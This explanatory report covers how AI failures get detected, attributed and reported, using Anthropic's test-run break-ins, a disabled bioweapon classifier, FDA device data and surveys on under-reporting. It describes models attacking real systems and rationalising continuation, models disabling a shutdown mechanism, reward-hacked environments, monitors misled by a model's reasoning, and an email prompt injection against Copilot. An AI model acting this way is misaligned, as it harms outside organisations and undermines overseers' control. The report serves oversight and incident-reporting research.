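| Remaining break-in found by the July review | April or later | 24 July | at most 16 weeks |
| First visa application | May | by 11 October | at most 23 weeks |
| Nineteen further visa applications | August | by 11 October | at most 10 weeks |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

In the cases with known dates, nearly all of the reporting delay passed before anyone noticed the failure. The police learned of the false tip 81 days after it arrived, and Anthropic took 72 of those days to discover it. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". But a rule requiring companies to notify victims within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only eight days, and by two days for the organisation that a model broke into in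 April.

Late discovery also limits what anyone can do. Each of the seven runs behind the four break-ins involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone who had noticed within the first few hours could have stopped the run. By July, people could only repair the damage and warn the victims.

### A switch that turned off the log

Anthropic's test transcripts were at least in the archive, where someone could search them. In another case, which the company disclosed in a risk report on 14 August, a faulty setting removed the signals that would have shown reviewers where to look. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133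 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended for internal use only, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. If the logging had stayed on, the log would have filled with dangerous requests that nothing had blocked, and someone might have asked why. With both off, eleven months passed without an alert, which looked the same as if there had been no misuse. Separate switches for a safeguard and its log would have made the fault much easier to spot.

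Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could do the missing checks later. It had a Claude model check everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

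This settles the question fairly well for the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but much less well for the red-teaming transcripts. If about 35 of those 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of including none of them. A malicious contractor would also have been hardest to spot in red-teaming, because asking for dangerous information was part of the job. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

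The gap also distorted Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off. The report did not consider the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. The company also wrote that the discovery had made it think there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, because the fault left no trace where reviewers would have looked.

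In April 2026, an outsider tipped Anthropic off to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had been using models for purposes outside their assigned work, and the access route had been open for several weeks by then. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Its risk report also covers a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the contents list in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the document.

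### A handful of cases among millions

Searching every transcript produces far more flags than serious incidents, because such incidents are very rare. In Anthropic's wide scan, the first stage flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. The four known incidents consisted of seven runs, so if each run counts as one transcript, about one flag in 1.3 million pointed to a break-in.

No human team could have read all the flagged transcripts. Reading 9.2 million of them at two minutes each would take about 307,000 hours, or a year's work for 170 people, and two minutes is far too little for a run in which a model worked for 10 hours or more. Anthropic therefore had to use a model for most of the reading, so the result depends on how well that model recognises incidents.

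The proportion of flags that point to real cases depends on how common real cases are (p), the share of real cases the search flags (c), and the share of harmless transcripts it flags (f).

share of flags that are real = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is tiny, false alarms dominate even if f is tiny too. Suppose that 10 million transcripts contain 10 real cases and that a reviewer needs five minutes per flag. The organisation can set its search to be more or less sensitive:

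| Setting | Harmless transcripts flagged | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | Total flags | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1% | 10 | 0 | 100,010 | 8,334 |
| Medium | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 10,009 | 834 |
| Strict | 0.01% | 6 | 4 | 1,006 | 84 |

At the medium setting, the search correctly passes over 99.9% of harmless transcripts and flags 90% of real cases, yet only one flag in about 1,100 is a real case. The strict setting saves 750 hours of reading but misses three more cases. Because the saved hours show up in the budget and the missed cases don't appear in any statistic, an organisation under pressure will tend to choose a setting that is too strict.

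A narrower search takes less work because real cases are more common in the transcripts it covers. In July, six of 141,006 runs were part of an incident, a rate nearly 3,000 times as high as in the wide scan. But a narrow search misses any incident outside the transcripts it covers, and Anthropic's guess about where to search had left out the transcripts with the January incident.

It is also hard to tell how many cases a search has missed. Anthropic's wide scan found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen. Capture-recapture gives a misleadingly good answer here. The July review found three incidents and the wide scan four, with three on both lists, so the formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none were missed. But the lists are not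 independent, because Anthropic designed the wide scan after it already knew about all four incidents. Both searches also relied on AI models to judge transcripts, so both would miss any kind of failure that such models tend to overlook.

Reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts would give only a loose upper limit on the number of missed incidents. If staff read 10,000 and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000, but there could still be up to about 140,000 incidents. A better test is to add artificial incidents to the archive and count how many the search finds. This estimates c directly, but only for the kinds of incident that someone thought to invent.

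### What reviewers do with a flag

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise a real case when they see one. At the medium setting, a reviewer who reads 100 flags a day would see a real case about once every eleven working days. After ten days of false alarms, the reviewer would naturally expect the next flag to be false too.

Anthropic has described a similar problem in training its models. It trains them on large numbers of simulated tasks, called environments. Automated monitors flagged those that seemed faulty, for example because a model could get full marks by cheating, and a person then had to decide on each flag. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them, and in April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of those in use. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes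 dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments had stayed in training too long.

Workload is a more likely explanation for those dismissals than the rarity of problems alone, since more than one environment in ten had a problem. Another likely explanation is that agreeing with a flag meant taking the environment out of use until someone had fixed it. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should reduce wrong dismissals but makes each decision slower unless the company adds reviewers or the monitors become more precise.

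Software can also catch failures before a person reads anything. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that watches tests as they run. When it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to get out of the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a human. This could reduce a delay of months to seconds, without anyone having to search an archive. However, every false alarm now interrupts work. With 10 million runs and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier would stop 10,000 harmless runs.

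When Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the earlier incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour. One set of monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed one of the three main incidents, because the model's own reasoning misled them. By October the company had also built tools that blocked all the cases in its latest disclosure. These tests all used known cases, and a developer should expect a tool built after studying a failure to catch that failure. Anthropic seems to accept that such tests aren't enough. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

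In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

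That last point matters most for people outside the company, since it implies that a careful reader of the public report would get too favourable a picture. However, Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of the risk report and did not test the monitors. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but redacted nothing, and the changes METR made after Anthropic's feedback altered none of the conclusions. METR's investigation of the four break-ins should be more thorough, because METR has access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

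### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Anthropic could search its own tests freely because no customer's privacy was at stake. But when faults in its systems made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems appeared, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, according to the company's post-mortem. Those controls protect people who tell a chatbot about their health or their marriage, but they also slow down the search for faults.

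Outside researchers see even less. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for Stanford, Oxford and METR on samples of about 250,000 conversations each, drawn from April and May. The samples excluded business customers and developers who build their own products on Claude. For its coding tool, Anthropic included only consumer users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A sample of this size is large enough to study common behaviour, but it has only a 22% chance of containing even one example of a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Failures that occur mainly in business use may not appear at all.

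Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, so a later search for missed failures would find nothing. In 2026 the company began requiring that all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which are among its most capable, be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. It promised to use the data only for safety and not for training. According to Anthropic's help pages, customers who have switched off retention on Microsoft's Azure cloud must set up a separate subscription to use these models. On some other cloud services, the cloud provider keeps the records.

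Some users objected to the data retention. In lebovic's online forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter pointed out that the company promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and that for a coding agent "all traffic" can amount to a customer's entire codebase. The objection is reasonable, because stored conversations can help a developer find failures but can also leak, and courts can order companies to hand them over.

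Yet 30 days is short compared with the delays in Anthropic's own tests. The rule applies to customers' traffic, not to those tests, but if the company had deleted test transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the records of the January and April break-ins and the false police tip before anyone looked. A company also has to search its records before it deletes them. If it keeps them for 30 days and searches every 90, it will see only a third of what happened. Even if it searched at least every 30 days and saw everything, it couldn't check older records when a new kind of failure came to light elsewhere.

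A company could ease the conflict by deleting the text of conversations after, for example, a month, but keeping a record for a year or more of when each session took place, which model ran it and which outside systems the model contacted. This record would not reveal what a user wrote, though it could still be sensitive. It would be enough to show that a supposedly sealed test had been online, without relying on the model's own account of what it was doing.

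Casar asked Anthropic whether it or its testing partner had kept network logs of the test environments, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic's July disclosure gives part of the answer. The company wrote that both it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

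## Establishing that an AI system was responsible

To report a failure to the right person, people have to know whether an AI system was involved, whose system it was, and whether it caused the outcome. A customer whose bank refuses a loan application may never learn that a model scored it. A customer who does find out may still not know whether the model belongs to the bank or to a supplier. Even a badly flawed model may not have changed the decision, if a human reading the same application would also have refused it.

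Victims often have little chance of noticing that AI was involved. When hospital software that sorts scans by urgency ranks one too low, the patient experiences only a long wait. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) gives failure to connect an event with the device as one reason why problems with medical devices go unreported.

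Identifying the system usually takes records from more than one organisation. A shop that runs a customer-service assistant has the conversations and its own instructions to the model, but the developer may be the only one that knows the model changed the week before. Outsiders have even less evidence. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not know for days that the intruders in its systems were OpenAI's models.

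To show that a system caused the outcome, an investigator has to work out what would have happened without it. Running the model again may not settle this, because its outputs vary. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question 5% of the time, an investigator who asks it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing that answer. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

People are also involved in most decisions. The near-miss with the Chinese ship, for example, would not have happened without both the chatbot's error and an analyst who relied on it. Whoever writes the report can therefore accurately describe such an incident as either "AI error" or "human error".

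### AI devices in the FDA's database

Medicine has the best records on this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of device problems in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI devices and the 943 reports linked to them between 2010 and 2023.

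Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports), and the other is a home blood glucose monitor used with an app (275). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this can't be right, because the four largest product categories in their table add up to only 82%. The high concentration may only reflect more diligent reporting by the two manufacturers, and MAUDE doesn't record how often anyone uses a device.

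All of the reports lack the location of the event, 32% lack a date, and 30% lack the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, the figures are 90%, 22% and 13%. Location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients. Manufacturers can't always fill these gaps later. In one report, the maker of the glucose monitor noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

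The categories can mislead too. MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and 91% of the AI reports are malfunctions. Only two are deaths, both of users of the glucose monitor, and neither report gives any indication that the device was involved. One report counted as an injury concerns a patient who received a negative result from a heart analysis and later needed urgent treatment for serious chest pain, but the manufacturer found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. The only two reports on a remote patient monitoring system are counted as malfunctions, though in both the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

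A separate set of codes describes what went wrong with a device. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the set has 27 main categories, one of which covers software problems, including those of AI systems. A program crash and a model's wrong prediction can therefore fall into the same category.

A wrong prediction may not be a malfunction. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from this one case whether the device is faulty, because an 80% chance of disease implies a 20% chance of no disease. Detecting a fault requires a group of patients. If ten patients get an 80% prediction and six have the disease, this could easily be bad luck, since six or fewer would have it 12% of the time even if the device were perfectly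 accurate. If 100 patients get the same prediction, 60 or fewer would have the disease by luck less than once in 100,000 times. But if 60 do, the 40 healthy patients may have 40 different doctors, none of whom has any reason to file a report.

A device can also be accurate on average but wrong for one ethnic group, or become less accurate as a hospital's patients change. Neither problem fits a form about a single event. Babic and colleagues also give the example of a triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it useless. Nobody reports a malfunction, so the manufacturer has no report to pass on. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on changes in the data and conditions of use and on how the device performs, including for different groups. This would catch some of the faults that individual reports can't, though it relies on manufacturers to look for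 them.

MAUDE seems to miss some problems that come to light in other ways. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse events for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. At least some devices were therefore recalled for a fault but had no adverse event on record. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI, which could mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to recognise.

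### Reporting on suspicion

Doctors can rarely prove that a drug caused a patient's illness either, so drug safety schemes ask them to report suspected reactions, and reviewers judge afterwards how likely it is that the drug was the cause. Reviewers check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking it and returned when the patient started again, and whether another drug or an illness could explain it. The World Health Organization's scale for these judgements runs from "certain" to "unlikely", with separate categories for reports that contain too little information.

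Some of these checks would be easier to do on AI systems than on drugs. Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, while rerunning a model on the same input in a sealed environment harms nobody and costs little. But the investigator needs the same version of the model, the same settings and all the input the model had received up to the incident.

Regulators also pool the reports and look for combinations of product and event that turn up more often than expected. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which compares the mix of reports about one product with the mix of reports about others. The counts that Babic and colleagues published are enough for an example:

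| | Injury reports | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose monitor | a = 42 | b = 233 |
| Other AI devices | c = 42 | d = 626 |

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (42 / 233) / (42 / 626) = 2.7

The odds that a report describes an injury are 2.7 times as high for the glucose monitor as for the other devices (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.2). Regulators often treat a ratio as a signal worth investigating if the whole interval is above 1, so this one would qualify.

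But nearly half of the comparison group's reports concern the microbe-identification system, which works on samples in a laboratory and has only 3 injury reports out of 319. Excluding it leaves 39 injury reports and 310 others, and the ratio falls to 1.4, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.3. The signal disappears even though the glucose monitor's own reports are unchanged. A ratio like this can suggest where to look, but an investigator has to choose the comparison group carefully and then read the reports.

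The reporting odds ratio is popular because it needs no data on how many people use a product. For the same reason, it can't show how often the product does harm. Suppose a chatbot has 400 reports, 40 of them about self-harm, while all other chatbots together have 5,000, of which 100 are about self-harm. The ratio is (40 × 4,900) / (360 × 100) = 5.4, which looks alarming. But if the chatbot handled 20 million conversations and the others 10 million, it had 2 reports of self-harm per million conversations and the others had 10. Its ratio is high only because its users rarely reported anything else.

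When reports suggest that a drug causes harm, regulators can compare the number of reports with sales or prescriptions. The equivalent for AI would be the number of conversations or tasks, broken down by model version and type of use. Companies have these figures but seldom publish them in enough detail. AI also lacks a common pool of reports that includes ordinary complaints, so comparing one system's reports with those about other systems would be unreliable too.

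### What an investigator needs to know about an agent

Failures involving AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and payment systems, have more possible causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides these into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include the model's training and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent finds. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a human.

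One incident can have several causes. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an agent that reads the page sends its user's private data to a stranger. The software failed to filter the page, the page was malicious, and the agent treated the hidden text as a request from its user. The developer could improve the filter or retrain the model, and the deployer could block the website.

To find out which causes applied, Ezell and colleagues want some information in every incident report and the rest in storage for investigators who ask for it:

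| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, including reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, public documentation, settings that aren't sensitive | Training methods and a log of changes; in severe cases, access to the model |
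| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What the agent did with them, what they returned, any errors, and how the agent got access |

The developer has the training records and often the model's reasoning, while the user may be the only one who knows which accounts the agent could access. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer these details, as many software companies already do after a crash. They also recommend keeping logs longer when an agent handles money or other sensitive matters.

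Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories explain what happened but not why the model followed the commands hidden in the email. It may have mistaken them for a request from the user, or it may have identified them as hidden commands and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues argue that without the logs and the model's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the fix was adequate.

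Access to stored text may not be enough either. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of misbehaving agents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. The outside team that examined the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent only six days at OpenAI, according to METR's summary as reposted by beSpacific (2026). They looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. Six days is enough to establish much of what the agents did in one week, but not to trace the behaviour back through months of training.

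### Identifiers for agents

Logs help only if someone knows whom to ask for them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes giving agents identifiers, which would let a website or another company recognize that it is dealing with an AI agent. An identifier could also show which system the agent runs on, which session it belongs to and whom to contact about it. If the false homicide tip had included one, the Philadelphia police could have asked Anthropic about the tip in July, rather than waiting until October to learn its source.

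Agent identifiers could endanger users' privacy. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and reconstruct what its user had bought, read and asked about. The deployer could avoid this by issuing a new identifier for each session, while keeping a private list of which user each belonged to. This would prevent casual tracking, but a hacker might steal the list or a court might demand it.

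Identifiers are also easy to evade. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave the identifier out, and an agent that operates an ordinary browser can look much like a person. A criminal could copy another company's identifier unless it came with a digital signature that the website could check. A valid identifier is therefore good evidence that an agent was involved, but a missing one doesn't rule that out. Identifiers would help most with accidents such as the police tip, where the company has no wish to hide, and least with deliberate attacks.

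### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

Even a company with all the records can reach the wrong conclusion at first. On 30 July, Anthropic described the break-ins it had found during its cybersecurity tests as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. According to Anthropic, the models attacked real organisations because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

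By 31 August, Anthropic had identified two alignment issues in addition to the operational failure, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In its full assessment on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that the models had shown recklessness in pursuit of their task and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

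Several experiments led to the new diagnosis. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised such evidence for only 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question and the original model often didn't address whether the systems were real. But the copies' answers show that the model could recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish.

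Anthropic also restarted the run just before a harmful decision and added signs that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about the same rate as before. If a mistaken belief that the systems were simulated had been driving the behaviour, weakening that belief should have made more difference. Telling the model outright that the system was live did stop the original plan every time, although in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

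Reruns also undermined the most encouraging part of the July account. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off only about 5% of the time, and the company now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. A single transcript can't show how a model usually behaves.

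Anthropic ran different models through a simulated version of the test to separate the model's contribution from the environment's. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, two newer models in about a third, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. These differences suggest that the faulty environment alone did not explain the behaviour. The rates themselves are less informative, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was right.

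The operational diagnosis was incomplete, though Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same outside partner had built all four tests, which makes this partly a failure in the company's supply chain. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it now thinks it was a mistake to leave certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training, including one in which the model could succeed only by accepting that it had failed.

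### Misalignment or mistake

Investigators can also mistake alarming behaviour for misalignment when it has a more innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on finding out why models misbehave, lists ten such cases. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow it. This looked like self-preservation, but the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more, and the behaviour disappeared when researchers made the priority clear.

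The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intentions. The remedy depends on which it was. If a confused model deletes the code that monitors it, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. A model that deleted the code on purpose would find a way round the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

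The label also tends to determine who hears of the failure. A configuration error goes to the infrastructure team and perhaps a supplier, who can fix it and close the case. Misalignment concerns the people who train the model, the executives who decide whether to release it, and every customer who already uses it. If the label is "user error", the report may go no further than the user's manager, even though the FDA's rules list user error among the possible causes of a reportable event. The company usually makes the first diagnosis, and it has an incentive to prefer a label that sends the report to fewer people.

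An early report could therefore state the cause as a suspicion, as drug safety reports do, and go to everyone who would need to know about any of the plausible causes. Anthropic said in July that its account might change, and urged other developers to review their own tests and their suppliers' infrastructure. But a developer that followed this advice in early August could have found every connection properly sealed while its model still had the same tendencies as Mythos 5.

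## Why people and companies choose not to report

Someone who has noticed an AI failure and has a fair idea of its cause still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Reporting it takes time and can immediately bring blame, embarrassment, and trouble with a colleague or boss. The people who benefit are mostly strangers, who will never know that they avoided an accident.

### What hospital staff say stops them

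*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six South Australian hospitals. Nearly all knew their hospital had a reporting system, but 35% of the doctors and 11% of the nurses had never filed a report. The survey asked about 19 possible reasons for not reporting. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* gives the answers of 211 cancer-care staff to a very similar list.

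| Share who agreed | Australian doctors | Australian nurses | Cancer-care staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I never get feedback | 58% | 62% | 34% |
| The form takes too long | 54% | 44% | 34% |
| I forget when I'm busy | 47% | 48% | 31% |
| I worry about legal action | 21% | 21% | 59% |
| I don't want to get into trouble | 11% | 19% | 61% |
| I worry about disciplinary action | 8% | 18% | 49% |

The Australians mostly complained about the effort of reporting and the lack of response, while the cancer-care staff were mostly afraid. The difference may be partly because the Australian system gave reporters legal immunity. Evans and colleagues also suspect that some staff hid their fears in case someone identified them, even though the survey was anonymous. *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* found that the main barriers for 308 Jordanian nurses were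 worry about discipline, fear of blame and forgetting. Hospital staff in *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* named lack of feedback (31%) and long, complex forms (30%).

Fear alone doesn't explain who reports. The Australian nurses were twice as likely as the doctors to worry about discipline, yet much more likely to have filed a report. More of the nurses also knew where to find the form (88%, compared with 43% of the doctors), and 38% of the doctors didn't know whose responsibility it was to report.

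The most detailed recent figures come from a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses at one large Chinese hospital, published in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Over the previous 12 months, 1,551 had seen at least one near-miss, most often a discrepancy in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Of those nurses, 1,073 (69%) had not formally reported any. The share of near-misses that went unreported could be higher, because a nurse who saw five and reported one counts as having reported.

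These nurses named fear of blame (63%), lack of time (57%) and fear of damaging relationships (56%) as barriers to reporting. Most (65%) agreed that reporting prevents future harm, but only 36% found the process easy and only 23% said they received feedback.

In a survey by Li and colleagues, a rise of one standard deviation in how well nurses thought the reporting system worked went with 2.2 times the odds of having reported a near-miss. How comfortable nurses felt about speaking up made no difference after adjustment for other factors. A likely explanation is that a nurse who tells the surgeon about a missing sponge has already protected the patient, and may see the form as paperwork about a solved problem. However, a single survey can't show whether the good opinion of the system or the reporting came first, and nurses who have filed a report know more about the system.

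Many staff don't think near-misses are worth reporting. In the Australian survey, 36% of doctors and 49% of nurses saw no point in it, and more experienced nurses were more sceptical. Only 42% of staff thought they should always report a drug error caught before it reached the patient. In a study of 1,380 Taiwanese nurses, summarised in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, 41% were committed to reporting near-misses and 49% to reporting errors. *Beyond Blame*, based on interviews with 28 specialist physicians in the UK, found that fear of blame and a common belief that errors are inevitable both discouraged doctors from reporting errors.

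### Silence in other workplaces

Most offices don't have a form for reporting problems, as hospitals do, so employees have to tell their boss. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of the 40, 34 (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise something they considered important. The most common fear was being labeled, for example as a "troublemaker" (30%), followed by damaging relationships (27.5%), making no difference (25%), being punished (22.5%) and harming someone else (20%).

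All 40 were part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up, so the 85% may not hold for employees in general. Their reasons are more informative. Milliken and colleagues argue that people fear being labeled a "complainer" because coworkers then stop sharing information and cooperating with them, and eventually they can't do their job well. A law against retaliation can stop a company from firing someone, but it can hardly make coworkers include that person in meetings.

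In 26 of the 34 cases, the interviewee thought that others knew of the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. This is dangerous because a manager who hears nothing may wrongly conclude that nobody saw a problem. More than a third of the interviewees had kept quiet about how their organisation worked or performed. One, at a non-profit, said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". According to NYU Stern, Morrison and others later linked such silence to a feeling of powerlessness in three studies, including a laboratory experiment.

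A bonus for a low injury count gives workers even more reason not to report injuries. Suppose a company promises each member of a crew of 20 an extra $500 for a year without a recorded injury. A worker who sprains a wrist in December and reports it costs the crew $10,000. Once the injury has happened, the crew can keep the bonus only if it goes unrecorded. Broken legs are hard to hide, so the bonus mainly suppresses reports of minor injuries.

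Under 2018 guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, employers may offer such prizes only if they take adequate steps to ensure that workers feel free to report. The guidance reflects a judgement about incentives and doesn't measure how many reports the prizes suppress. An AI company would create the same problem if it rewarded a team for a low number of incidents, especially if the team kept the count itself.

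### When reporting pays for a company

Economists have a simple model of the company's choice. In Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a certain amount, r, or stay silent and risk a larger penalty, s. The probability of discovery is p. Someone who cares only about the average cost will report if

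r ≤ p × s

Suppose reporting an AI failure would cost a company $2 million, and concealing it would cost $20 million if it were discovered. A safe harbour would cut the cost of reporting to $0.5 million.

| Situation | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of discovery | $1 million | $2 million | Silence |
| 15% chance of discovery | $3 million | $2 million | Reporting |
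| 5% chance, with safe harbour | $1 million | $0.5 million | Reporting |

Reporting costs less than concealment once the chance of discovery passes 10%, or 2.5% with the safe harbour. If the chance is 5% and there is no safe harbour, a regulator could have the same effect by raising the penalty for concealment above $40 million. But this works only if the company has that much to lose, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay.

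Leniency weakens the incentive to prevent failures. At a 5% chance of discovery, a failure costs the company $1 million on average without the safe harbour and $0.5 million with it. Kaplow and Shavell propose setting the cost of reporting at, or just below, the average cost of staying silent. Here that would be slightly under $1 million, so the company would report and still have almost as much reason to be careful as without the safe harbour. The regulator would also save the expense of investigating companies that had already confessed. But to set the right amount, the regulator would need to know the chance of discovery, and nobody knows what share of AI failures comes to light.

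The chance of discovery depends partly on the company's own staff. If ten employees know about a failure and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, and silence is still slightly cheaper for the company in the example. If each has a 2% chance, the total rises to 18% and reporting is cheaper. Protecting employees who talk to outsiders can therefore lead a company to report a failure, even if no employee ever talks.

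The model also assumes that the company knows what it has done. A company that never searches its records finds nothing to report. If the law punishes companies only for concealing failures they know about, a company may do best by not looking, and a tougher penalty for concealment would strengthen that incentive.

### Costs that a safe harbour doesn't remove

r includes every cost of reporting, but a regulator controls only some of them. It can waive its own fine, but it usually can't stop victims from suing, and they may use the company's report as evidence. If lawsuits raised the cost of reporting from $0.5 million to $5 million, the company in the example would stay silent unless the chance of discovery was at least 25%. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary system meant for learning fails if the agency that receives the reports also issues fines, so few systems try to do both.

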